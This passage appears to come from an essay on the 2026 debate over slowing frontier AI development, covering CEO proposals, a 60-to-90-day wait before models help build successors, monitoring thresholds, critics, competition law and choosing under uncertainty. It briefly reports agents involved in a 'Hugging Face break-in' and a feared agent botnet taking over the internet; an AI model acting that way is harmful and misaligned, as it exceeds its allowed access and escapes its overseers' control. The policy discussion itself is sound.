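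Each company might prefer that everyone slowed down, but any company that does so alone falls behind. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Altman said in the same month that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. On the continuum view, this is the best reason to slow down, because resilience takes time to build.

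In September 2026, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. They can learn much more from current models, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that researchers still can't learn from these models how an AI would behave once it could take over.

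The four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training an advanced model or using it internally, as well as before release.
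- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

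The waiting period is meant to prevent runaway self-improvement. If each generation of AI has to help build the next, a 60-day wait allows about six generations a year at most, and a 90-day wait allows about four. The rule would matter little while each generation takes many months to build, but it would matter a great deal if that fell to a few weeks. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, as Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. That would allow up to 26 generations a year. Companies could also weaken the rule by making many small improvements, unless regulators added them together.

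Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved to alignment, security and similar work, although smaller-scale research on new models continued.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the main test at the first would be whether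 people could still monitor the model.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

### Objections to slowing down

Some people who fear total failure think these plans are too weak. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a halt neither possible nor desirable. He thinks that it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that it would deprive people of great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. If he is wrong about safety, a delay of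 six weeks or even two years may achieve nothing, since MIRI expects alignment to take generations.

Mowshowitz makes a related objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to copy them, but admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's practices are still far from adequate, so he considers this a bad trade.

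Other critics think the plans go too far. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to shape the rules to keep out competitors. Le Pogam co-founded the AI video company Argil, so he may have an interest in light regulation, but his objection about officials applies to any off switch. Amodei's waiting period is fairly mild by Kapoor and Narayanan's test for extraordinary measures. Although it restricts companies because of a harm that people expect but haven't yet seen, it would go through Congress and apply only to the companies creating the risk.

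The September agreement also hasn't stopped competition. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four advanced Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and has since paused further releases of advanced models until it is better at detecting misuse.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to stop work on their best products may be breaking it. An article in Lawfare argues that this uncertainty discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could protect them. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four versions of an agreed pause, from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one that the law requires. A legal requirement would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with one another. It would also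 solve the prisoner's dilemma within one country. This helps explain why the AI Futures Project suggests that starting with American regulation may be good, although its earlier plan put international agreement first. American regulation would still leave foreign competitors free to continue.

### Choosing without knowing which view is right

When the two views lead to different conclusions about a measure, decision-makers need a way to choose under uncertainty. One option is to maximise expected value, as in the earlier funding example, but the answer can depend on guesses about how well alignment research works.

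Another is to spread the effort across several possibilities. Anthropic calls this a portfolio approach in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* and considers three scenarios. If making AI safe is easy, the main dangers are misuse and other familiar harms. If it is difficult but possible, safety research matters most. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic should collect the evidence and warn the world not to build dangerous AI. In his November essay, Amodei still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The plan therefore works only if Anthropic can recognise that situation in time, despite its strong commercial reasons not to.

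A foundation can use a portfolio more easily than an AI company can, because it doesn't have to build advanced models to fund research on all three possibilities. Diminishing returns are another reason to spread the money. But projects in a portfolio can undermine each other. Someone who spent half of a budget on releasing open-weight models and half on campaigning for a halt might achieve less than by spending it all on either one.

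A more cautious approach is to prefer measures that are useful under both views, such as incident reporting and model security. This avoids the worst mistakes and is easier to defend to people who disagree. But the most powerful measure against one kind of disaster may do little against the other. For example, a halt could be the only way to prevent total failure, but a funder who supported only uncontroversial measures would never fund one.

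Where measures conflict, it also matters whether people can reverse them. A company that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it can't take them back after releasing them. Governments can end a halt if the danger turns out to be small, though that wouldn't bring back the people a delayed medicine would have saved.
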